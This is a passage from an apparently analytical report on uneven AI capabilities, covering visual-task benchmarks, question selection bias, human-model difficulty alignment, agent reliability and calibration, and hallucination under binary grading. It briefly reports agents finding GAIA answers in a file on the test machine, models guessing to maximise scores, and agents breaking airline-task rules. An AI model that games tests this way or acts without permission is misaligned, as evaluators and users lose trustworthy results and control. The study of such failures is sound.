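AI models used to be strikingly weak at visual tasks. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues first gave six models, most of them from 2024, parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Nearly all scored above the 98th percentile of people on verbal understanding and working memory. On visual reasoning, five scored below the 1st percentile, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored at the 10th. All six were in roughly the bottom 0.1% at saying what was missing from a picture.

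The researchers then wrote a new and larger set of questions, the AIQ Benchmark, and gave it to six Gemini models. The benchmark includes 39 algebra problems in two forms, words and pictures. In an easy one, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses on a pair of scales, and the model has to work out what would balance one yellow triangle (one purple cross). The table shows some of the results for the three Pro models.

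| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |
| Picking out a reversed string of digits | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |

In the table, the Gemini Pro models gained more points on algebra in pictures than in words, although Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that algebra improved far faster in words. The models scored higher in words up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap has since closed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one problem in each form. Both scores are so close to 100% that the test could no longer detect any difference that might remain on harder problems.

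The abstract also describes the models' grasp of visual scenes as largely stagnant, a description that fits the older models better than the newest. The error rate for finding what was missing from a picture fell from 45% to 20%, with most of the improvement after Gemini 2.5 Pro, but error rates on the other tasks in the table fell more. The 20% error rate reflects a score of 79.6% on only 49 pictures, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

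Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at this task than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but there are no human scores for the new questions, so we can't say whether it is still worse than most people. Many of the questions are clearly not easy for people. Some strings of digits are up to 1,600 digits long, and the researchers made the missing parts of the pictures subtler than in the original intelligence test.

Clock reading is a clearer case of failure at a familiar task, because people have also taken the test mentioned earlier. The best model was right about half of the time, and people about nine times out of ten. This single comparison can't show a trend, because there is no earlier score. On ordinary computer tasks, which require understanding what is on a screen, Stanford HAI reports that models' success rate rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of people's. Robots complete only 12% of real household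 tasks. These chores are close to what Moravec had in mind, but the robots' hardware is partly responsible for the failures, so the figure doesn't measure the AI model alone.

### One number for unevenness

A score of 80% may be poor on one test and excellent on another, so these results are hard to combine. The jaggedness index described earlier, from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with this by comparing every score with people's scores. The index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, the researchers meant those figures to illustrate the method, and two tests can't establish that models are becoming less jagged.

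Morris and colleagues suggest limiting how far above or below the human average a score can count, for example to three standard deviations, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. Their example compares the models with mathematical experts on one test and more ordinary participants on the other. If the mathematics comparison had been with the general public, both models might well have reached that limit. The index would then still have fallen, from 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro, but both models would have looked more jagged.

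The limit can also hide differences. A model that was more than three standard deviations above the human average on every test would have an index of zero, even if it was much further ahead on some tests than on others. To include a new test, researchers need the average and the spread of people's scores, and neither exists for BrainBench, the altered puzzles or the AIQ questions.

### The selection problem

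Many of these tests consist of questions that their designers expected models to fail. Tang drew the categories in BrainBench from earlier studies, online collections of AI mistakes and exploratory testing. The designers of SimpleBench, as Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes, wanted questions that would challenge the models of the time. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often users will run into them. The results for GPT-4o show how much depends on the choice of questions:

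| Test | Where the questions came from | Share GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned older tests | General tests, many of them sampled at random | 2.4% |
| BrainBench | Known types of AI failure | 60.3% |
| Altered puzzles | Famous puzzles with small changes | 80.4% |

If one in 200 of a user's easy requests contained a trap like those in BrainBench, and the rest resembled the cleaned older tests, GPT-4o would fail about 2.7% of the requests. The traps would account for only 0.3 percentage points of that.

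Selecting questions that an older model failed can also exaggerate improvement. For example, an older and a newer model might each miss 200 out of 10,000 easy questions, with 100 of those misses in common. On a test made from the older model's 200 failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 50%, although both fail 2% of easy questions. This could explain some of the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on BrainBench, if the mistakes that inspired its questions were typical of GPT-4o's generation.

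Choosing questions that models had failed is unlikely to explain the whole improvement on easy tasks. Vendrow and colleagues did not choose questions this way, and stronger models still made fewer errors.

Developers can also patch a known failure without making the model better at similar tasks. Once a question becomes famous, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", they can easily train the next model to answer it. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind. Malek and colleagues had models count letters in passages selected from a large collection, so o1's perfect score suggests that it had learned more than the answer to the "strawberry" question. o3 also did much better than GPT-4o on the rewritten puzzles, which don't resemble anything famous.

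New questions can also show that a failure is systematic. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models named the first of two events when asked which happened second. They generated more questions in the same form, and three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, failed over 85% of them, while other models had no trouble with the same wording. A developer who corrected only a model's answer to the original question would leave nearly all of these failures in place.

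It is harder to tell how far the gains on ARC-AGI carry over to other tasks. ARC Prize keeps the questions for its official scores private, but developers know the format and can train on similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report written before ARC-AGI-3 launched, argues that leading models could still reason only in areas their training had covered, and that this had led to new forms of contamination. It also describes networks that did competitively on the puzzles with just 7 million parameters and no general training beforehand. These networks can't write an email or read a clock, so success on the puzzles alone is poor evidence of wider ability. ARC Prize considers Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 meaningful progress towards generalisation, but points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do in the real world.

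## Do people and models find the same questions hard?

People and language models partly agree on which questions are hard. When researchers rank the same questions by difficulty for people and for models, the two rankings usually correlate weakly to moderately, and the correlation doesn't consistently rise with larger or newer models. This correlation doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks. In one study of exam questions, it was low even though most of the models solved nearly all the questions that students found easiest.

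### Two difficulties for every question

Item response theory, which exam designers use widely, estimates how hard a question is from who answers it correctly. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, mentioned earlier, which can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The chance of a right answer is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% when ability is one unit lower.

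Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. Fitting it separately to students' answers and AI models' answers gives each question two difficulties. The two difficulty rankings can be compared even if the AI models are far better than the students overall, because that affects the estimated abilities, not the order of the questions.

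If every test-taker answers every question, the Rasch ranking orders questions by how many test-takers got each one right. A study with 21 AI models can therefore sort questions into at most 22 levels of difficulty, from solved by no model to solved by all 21. Each question also gets a single difficulty for the whole group, which hides differences between models. A question that half of the models always solve and the other half always miss can look as hard as one that every model solves half the time.

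### Exam questions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models with students in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They used questions whose difficulty for students was already known, taken from four exams. More than 300 medical students, for example, had tried each question from the US medical licensing exam. They tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and measured two things that are easy to confuse.

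The researchers first showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard it would be for students. The correlation between these predictions and the real difficulty averaged only 0.28. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 had 0.34.

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't reliably improve the predictions, but the larger version did better in all three open model families they tested in two sizes. The correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.10 for Llama 2, from 0.24 to 0.35 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.26 to 0.31 for Qwen3. GPT-5's lower score depended partly on the instructions. When the researchers averaged its ordinary predictions with others it made when told to act as a weak, average or strong student, its correlation rose to 0.47, against 0.51 for GPT-4.1.

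Predicting which questions students find hard isn't evidence about where a model fails, just as a teacher may know which sums confuse children without being confused by them. So the researchers also had the models take the exams, fitted a Rasch model to their right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question was for them, and compared these estimates with those for students.

| Exam | Questions | Correlation of predictions with student difficulty | Correlation of models' own difficulty with student difficulty | Hardest third for students: solved by about 90% of models | Other questions: solved by about 90% of models |
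|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% | 78% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22% | 42% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% | 56% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32% | 66% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that the hardest group is exactly a third of the questions. On the medical exam, nearly all the models solved 70% of the questions that students found hardest and 78% of the rest, so how hard students found a question had little to do with whether the models could answer it. The relationship was clearer on the other three exams.

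Li and colleagues write that models' errors match student difficulty even less closely than the models' predictions of it do, but both correlations average 0.28. The two averages aren't strictly comparable. The one for predictions is an average of 21 separate correlations, while the one for errors treats all the models as one group, which usually reduces noise. On SAT maths, combining the best models' predictions produced a correlation of up to 0.66, well above the 0.39 for errors, so the claim seems right for that exam at least.

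Most of the disagreement came from questions that were hard for students and easy for models. The opposite was rare. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that most models missed was zero on two of the exams, 0.4% on Cambridge reading and 1.3% on SAT maths. This share only counts failures that most models have in common, so it would still be zero if every model missed a different 5% of the easy questions. Questions that medical students find easy may also be impossible for almost everyone else.

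### Why high scores hide agreement

A very accurate model can have a low correlation with human difficulty even if it fails only on the questions people find hardest. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions once each and misses only the ten that people find hardest. Its success rate drops straight from 100% to 0% at those ten questions. But the rank correlation between human difficulty and the model's errors is only 0.17, because the other 990 questions are tied for the model, while for people they differ in difficulty. If the model missed the hardest 10% of questions, the correlation would be 0.52, and if it missed the hardest half, 0.87.

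As models improve on a fixed test, the correlation can therefore fall without any change in which questions are hard for them. Averaging over many models or attempts helps, but only if some of them still fail. On the medical exam, about three quarters of the questions were each solved by at least 19 of the 21 models. If we treat those questions as tied, the highest possible correlation is about 0.75. That is still far above 0.13, so high scores alone can't explain the low agreement. But the ranking depends on relatively few failures, many by the weakest models, and chance may have strongly influenced those failures.

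Under the Rasch model, we should expect this problem with both very strong and very weak models. Suppose two questions have difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with an ability of 1 would solve the first 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time, a difference that is easy to detect. A model with an ability of 6 would solve them 99.8% and 98.2% of the time, and a researcher would need hundreds of attempts to see which was harder. A very weak model would fail at both, so its results would be no more informative.

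Grouping questions has the opposite effect and can make weak agreement look strong. If the correlation across individual questions is 0.3, sorting them by human difficulty and averaging the results in groups of 50 could raise it to about 0.9, because much of the variation between individual questions cancels out. This may be one reason success fell so regularly with difficulty in the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, which sorted its questions into 30 groups. Their tasks, which included sums of up to 100 digits, also covered a much wider range of difficulty than most exams, which makes any real relationship easier to see.

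### Sentences that mislead readers

Garden-path sentences are hard for people because they lead readers to an interpretation that they then have to abandon. For example, people reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" may at first think that the man hunted the deer. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence, four of which were garden-path sentences.

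People answered only 28.3% of the questions correctly, well below what guessing would achieve on the yes-or-no questions that made up most of the test. This was partly because each word appeared for 0.4 seconds, participants couldn't go back, and not answering within five seconds counted as a mistake. The models had access to the whole sentence at once.

The kinds of sentence that larger models found hardest were closer to those that people found hardest. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest correlation with the human ranking, at 0.93. But the rankings have only seven places, so swapping two neighbours changes the correlation by 0.036, and o4-mini's ranking is two such swaps from the human one. The highest of so many results is also probably due partly to luck. The rise in correlation with model size within most of the open model families is better evidence than o4-mini's score.

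Amouyal and colleagues also paired every difficult sentence with an easier version, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". People did worse on the difficult version of all seven kinds. The models generally did too, unless they were weak enough at that kind of sentence to do badly on both versions or strong enough to do well on both. GPT-5, for example, correctly answered every question about difficult sentences with two easily confused people, such as a banker and a barber, so there was no gap to compare with the human one. On garden-path sentences, it scored only 46.8% with little reasoning.

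### Words that people find and models miss

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), scaling raised models' scores but did not improve their agreement with people on which words were hard. The study used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players make words from seven letters. Each word must have at least four letters and include one particular letter, and letters can be reused. The newspaper provides each word's success rate among 10,000 players per puzzle.

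The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 83% higher overall than the 4-billion-parameter version. But the correlation with human difficulty stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 across the four standard versions in that range. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about twice as high as the best Qwen model and had correlations of 0.41 and 0.42. They differ from Qwen3 in many ways, so we can't attribute the closer agreement to size.

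Some words that most players found were almost invisible to the models:

| Word | Players who found it | Share of attempts in which models missed it |
|---|---|---|
| toon | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% |

These miss rates combine 39 set-ups, 30 of which used Qwen3 models. Even the best Qwen set-up found only 23% of all the words, so a miss rate above 90% is less remarkable than it looks. But Claude and GPT-5-mini also missed "illicit" in at least 25 of their 27 attempts. The word appeared in three puzzles, which makes 117 attempts across all the set-ups, and a miss rate of 98.3% means that only two succeeded.

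Tuck and Verma suggest that models neglect words with unusual letter patterns, but haven't tested this. A simpler explanation may be that the models tend to use each letter only once, even though the instructions allow repeats. All ten words in the paper's list of systematic failures use at least one letter twice. The comparison also favours people, because players can ask for hints, such as how many words of each length begin with a certain letter. And leaving "data" off a list is different from giving a wrong answer, since the models might well have recognised the word if asked whether it was valid.

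### Trivia and marking

Models can also fail at every level of difficulty within a subject. For *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open-weight models 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French from a quiz website, which labels each one as beginner, confirmed or expert. The models' overall accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 52% on confirmed and 48% on expert ones. Models likewise did better on the Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved.

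The pattern was different on the six topics where models did worst. Five French speakers did gradually worse on these topics as the questions got harder. The models stayed close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, even on beginner questions.

The researchers chose these topics because the models' average scores on them were low, and an average near 25% leaves little room for a decline. The flat line is therefore partly a result of the selection. It still shows that models can know almost nothing about a topic even when people can answer the beginner questions. Larger models were more accurate overall but remained weaker on popular culture than on subjects such as history. The study included no closed commercial models, and five people are too few for a precise comparison.

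How hard people found a marking task did not predict how well language models did it in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026). The paper combined 890 results from studies in which models marked children's short written answers. It measured a model's success by how closely its marks agreed with those of human markers, and human difficulty by how closely the human markers agreed with one another.

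Disagreement between human markers had an estimated effect of 0.00 on how well models marked the same exam questions, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. We might expect a relationship, since it is hard to agree with people who disagree among themselves, and the result is compatible with a modest one in either direction. The interval is wide because all 890 results came from the same ten questions, so there are only ten measurements of human difficulty. Disagreement between markers may also mean that the marking instructions are vague, in which case it is a poor measure of how hard the work is.

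### Do models agree with one another?

Li and colleagues compared models' predictions of how hard exam questions would be for students. The predictions correlated more strongly with one another than with the real difficulty, and the more advanced models agreed with each other most. The researchers call this a "machine consensus". It shows that models make similar judgments about what students find hard, but it doesn't show that they make the same mistakes when they take the exams.

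Tuck and Verma give more direct evidence from models' own performance. The correlation between different models' scores on the 58 puzzles averaged 0.457, higher than any model's correlation with human difficulty. However, the correlation between models was measured on whole puzzles, while the correlation with human difficulty was measured on single words. Whole-puzzle scores average out much of the noise across about 47 words, which makes agreement between models look stronger in comparison.

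Even so, the gap is larger than human difficulty alone would explain. If two models' results had only human difficulty in common, their correlation with each other would be roughly the product of their correlations with people. Two models that each have a correlation of 0.4 with people would then have a correlation of only about 0.16 with each other. A higher correlation means the models share some other source of difficulty, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

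The trivia results support the same conclusion. Mosolova and Seddah tested 30 models from Europe, Asia and North America and found them generally strong on history and geography and weak on music, films and news. All 30 correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India. Only four knew what was on the pin worn by Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, fewer than the seven or eight expected from random guessing. The researchers picked these two questions as striking examples, so they are weak evidence of how common such cases are.

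Shared mistakes make it less useful to check one model's work with another. If two models each get 10% of answers wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. If they always fail on the same questions, both will be wrong on 10%, and the second model may approve every mistake the first one makes.

### More than one kind of difficulty

A model's failures can follow a pattern even if they don't closely match people's, as the 18 rating scales of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest. The Rasch model gives each test-taker and each question a single number, which isn't enough if questions require several different abilities.

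In this invented example, questions make demands on two abilities, each rated from 0 to 5. The model's ability is 4 for knowledge and 1 for attention to letters, and it fails whenever a question demands more of either than it has:

| Question | Knowledge | Attention to letters | People who get it right | Does the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 1 | 0 | 97% | Yes |
| Count the e's in a long sentence | 0 | 3 | 90% | No |
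| Unscramble the name of a composer | 2 | 3 | 40% | No |
| Answer a graduate chemistry question | 4 | 0 | 5% | Yes |

The model solves the questions people find easiest and hardest but misses the two in between, so human success rates alone don't explain its results. The two ratings are enough to predict all four results.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues call their system of scales ADeLe. A language model rates the questions using written descriptions of each level. A statistical model then learns from an AI model's past results which combinations of demands that AI model can meet. The statistical model's predictions were accurate enough to show that failures were related to what the questions demanded.

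ADeLe's scales still describe demands that people would recognise. This suggests that models have the same kinds of abilities as people in different proportions, more than that they find entirely different things difficult. Those different proportions would explain why people and models agree about difficulty much more on some tests than on others. If a test mainly requires one ability, both should do worse as questions demand more of it, but if a test requires several, a question can be hard for people because of one demand and hard for a model because of another.

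*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a test with a single main demand. The researchers invented 200 grammars, each a set of rules for combining symbols, and asked eight models whether strings of symbols obeyed the rules. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all of them, including OpenAI's o3, fell to nearly the level of guessing on the larger grammars. The size of the grammar roughly predicted where the models would fail, without any data from people. People would probably find the larger grammars harder too, but the researchers didn't test any people.

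## Are newer models more consistent, and do they signal when they may be wrong?

Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but they aren't clearly better at identifying which of their answers are wrong. They are only a little more consistent from one attempt to the next. An unexpected error does less harm if it comes with a warning, or if it recurs so predictably that users learn to expect it, so this evidence is relevant to the expectation gap and the harm errors do. We can't infer much from it about the easy-task error rate, because few of the tasks are ones that nearly everyone would get right.

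### Doing the same task again

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

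They scored each agent on twelve metrics, grouped under four headings that they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Heading | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs stay the same over five runs of a task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
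| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results (three metrics) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the scores for the first three headings. Safety has its own score so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters.

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to what users would notice. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in 5 of 10 runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in 9 of 10 scores 0.64. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all 10 runs or fails in all 10.

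An agent can therefore look consistent because it usually fails. The researchers publish their scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. Only the four most accurate agents score higher. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, completes about half of its tasks. At 0.55, two runs of the same task end differently about 28% of the time, compared with 8% at the highest score, 0.87. If a series of models goes from failing nearly every task to completing half, we should expect its consistency to fall before it rises.

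Consistency also may not always be better for users. Suppose one agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks and scores 1 for consistency, while another has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run and scores 0.64. Users can learn which tasks the first agent fails and do those themselves. They can't do this with the second agent, but they can catch most of its errors by running each task twice and comparing the results, just as a second model is a better check when it makes different mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the consistent agent because it lets people divide work between themselves and the agent. This argument is convincing for recurring work but less so for one-off requests.

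Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more. The tests may also have hidden some improvement, because several of the older models ran with less deliberate randomness in their word choice than many of the newer ones. The researchers turned this randomness off where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those ran with the developers' defaults.

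Many agents still succeeded less often when the same request was worded differently. Their scores for this on the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96, which means they lost between 4% and 24% of their successes. The newest models generally did modestly better. By contrast, most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed.

### Knowing how often, and knowing when

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Suppose it reports 90% confidence in each of 100 tasks. If it completes 90 of them, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 1. If it completes only 60, it is overconfident by 30 points and scores 0.70.

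An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without helping a user decide which results to check. An agent that completes 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user find the 30 failures. A separate metric, discrimination, measures the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5, and perfect ones 1.

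Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Calibration, or how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, generally improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even the most accurate agent on the tracker, which completes 80% of its tasks, has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance. The highest discrimination score of any agent is 0.75.

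The overall score includes neither of these metrics directly. For all 15 agents, the published predictability score equals a third metric, the Brier score. This is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure). It rewards both calibration and discrimination, but it also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that completes half its tasks and reports 50% confidence every time scores 0.75. One that completes 80% and always reports 80% scores 0.84, although its confidence is no better at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

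By our calculation from the tracker's figures, 12 of the 15 agents would have had a better Brier score if they had reported their own average success rate as their confidence on every task. That average wasn't available to the agents in advance, but a company that has used an agent for a few months would know it. For most of these agents, the company's own records would be a better guide than the agent's stated confidence.

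Faulty answer keys make these results look worse than they should. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident seems overconfident if the official answer is wrong. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that such errors distort calibration most of all. The distortion probably grows as models improve, because faulty tasks make up a larger share of the apparent failures. If those failures fall from 60 to 20, five faulty tasks go from about 8% of them to 25%. If GAIA has faulty tasks too, they could explain some of the newest models' poor discrimination on it.

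### Did reliability really rise so little?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. In *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, the software company causaLens puts the yearly trends in their charts at about 0.21 for accuracy on GAIA and 0.03 for reliability. Those figures come from an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models. On τ-bench, reliability rose moderately.

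For the final version, the researchers added newer models and corrected two problems. Their original formula had scored outcome consistency as zero on every task where the five runs didn't all agree. Some agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies. After these corrections, they still found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

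The rise in reliability can look small or large depending on the scale. The table compares the least accurate agent on the tracker, which is also the least reliable, with the most reliable one. The last column shows how much of the gap between the first agent's score and a perfect score the second agent closes.

| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
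| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 70% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 72% |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 58% |

Accuracy differs by 58 points and reliability by only 18, but the weaker agent's reliability score was already 0.69, so it had much less room to rise. Measured as a share of the weaker agent's gap to a perfect score, the two differences are fairly similar. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, which is strong evidence that the two are related. This correlation compares agents with one another, not older models with newer ones, so it doesn't contradict the flat trend on GAIA.

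The equal weighting also affects the result. Robustness makes up a third of the score and is close to its maximum even for weak agents, which flattens the overall trend. Without it, the difference between the two agents in the table would be about 0.26 instead of 0.18. Two thirds of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same kinds of action, in the same order and at the same cost. An auditor may care about this, but someone who only wants the refund to be correct probably won't. Reliability would appear to vary about as much as accuracy if the score counted only predictability, and to have hardly changed if it counted only consistency.

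The researchers chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they did not pick them to produce this result. In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also concede that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since people may tolerate rare errors even if they can't predict them. For agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they put that point somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

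On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than earlier models, such as those against changing a booking without permission. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Do models decline when they should?

The most useful warning a model can give is to decline to answer when it would have to guess. Early post-trained models had almost stopped doing this, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames the way developers score them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who train and choose models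 by such scores end up with models that guess.

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model breaks even when it is 75% sure, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3. At 20% confidence, a guess now loses 2.2 points on average, so the model should decline to answer.

OpenAI illustrated the argument in 2025 with two of its small reasoning models, which answered short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA:

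| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, three-point penalty | −201 | −56 |

The newer model scores two points lower on accuracy, the usual measure, but gives about a third as many wrong answers. It declined half the questions with little loss of accuracy, so it must have some ability to recognise which ones it would get wrong. OpenAI chose this single pair of models to make its case, and few people could answer such obscure questions from memory. Even so, such models evidently don't have to answer almost every question, as the older one did.

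A penalty or Moros-Daval's proposal to replace low-confidence answers with "I don't know" can reduce errors only as far as a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues checked what would happen if agents dropped the tasks they were least confident about. On GAIA, most agents' accuracy on the remaining tasks rose modestly, with larger gains for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On τ-bench, most agents would have done about as well by dropping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to choose the right ones. If told to decline more often, the other agents would refuse many tasks they could have done and still make many of their mistakes.

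### Problems that models consider easy

Models can also give a warning before they start, by recognising that a problem is hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and 38 models. Each problem had two versions, one with and one without a passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. The models answered every version five times, with and without a request to explain their reasoning. In a separate conversation, they rated how hard each problem was from 1 to 10 without solving it.

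Without the passage, the models got 58.7% of answers right. The passage lowered their accuracy by about 12 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The damage was greatest on the problems that the models themselves had rated easiest:

| Model's difficulty rating | Right without the passage | Right with the passage | Loss in points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% |
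| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% |

The correlation between a model's difficulty rating and its accuracy was only −0.185. The ratings were somewhat informative, because accuracy was much lower on the problems rated hardest. But models did no better on the problems they rated easiest than on those in the next-easiest group, so a low rating didn't guarantee success.

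The finding that the distracting passage hurts most on "easy" problems is less secure. A model that never solves a problem without the passage can't do worse with it, and this was so in 42% of the cases rated hardest and 14% of those rated easiest. In the full data, the loss shrank by 1.8 percentage points for each extra point of rated difficulty. When Akimitsu left out the cases a model had never solved without the passage, this fell to 1.4. Leaving out those it had solved less than half the time reduced it to 0.9, too little to distinguish from chance. These smaller samples are also biased, because they favour cases where the model happened to do well without the passage. As a share of right answers, the loss is still larger on the problems rated easiest, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of nearly 3.

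These problems were also rated as easy by models, not by people. Most people couldn't solve any of them, and Akimitsu didn't test whether the passage would distract economists too. The experiment is therefore evidence about misplaced confidence, not about failures at tasks people find easy. The title goes further than the data in one respect. Models rated the problems only 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale when the passage was present, which could be chance, and nobody asked them how confident they were in their answers.

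Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points, and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection against distraction, because the difference could be chance. But the models that reason started from a much higher score, so they lost 17% of their right answers, while the others lost 31%. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. Akimitsu didn't compare models by release date, so the result doesn't show whether newer ones are harder to distract.

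Repeating the question would have exposed few of these errors. On average, the models' answers were about as stable over the five attempts with the passage as without it. Models that reason by default gave slightly less consistent answers with the passage. Models with no reasoning mode gave more consistent answers, because they tended to repeat the same wrong one.

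## Can people predict where a newer model will fail?

People are often bad at predicting where a language model will fail, partly because they expect it to struggle with the same things a person would. It isn't clear whether newer models are easier or harder to predict, because the main experiments used models from 2023 or earlier and none tested people again after better models came out. These experiments measure the difference between what people expect of a model and how it performs, which can be large even if the model rarely fails at easy tasks.

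### From one answer to the next

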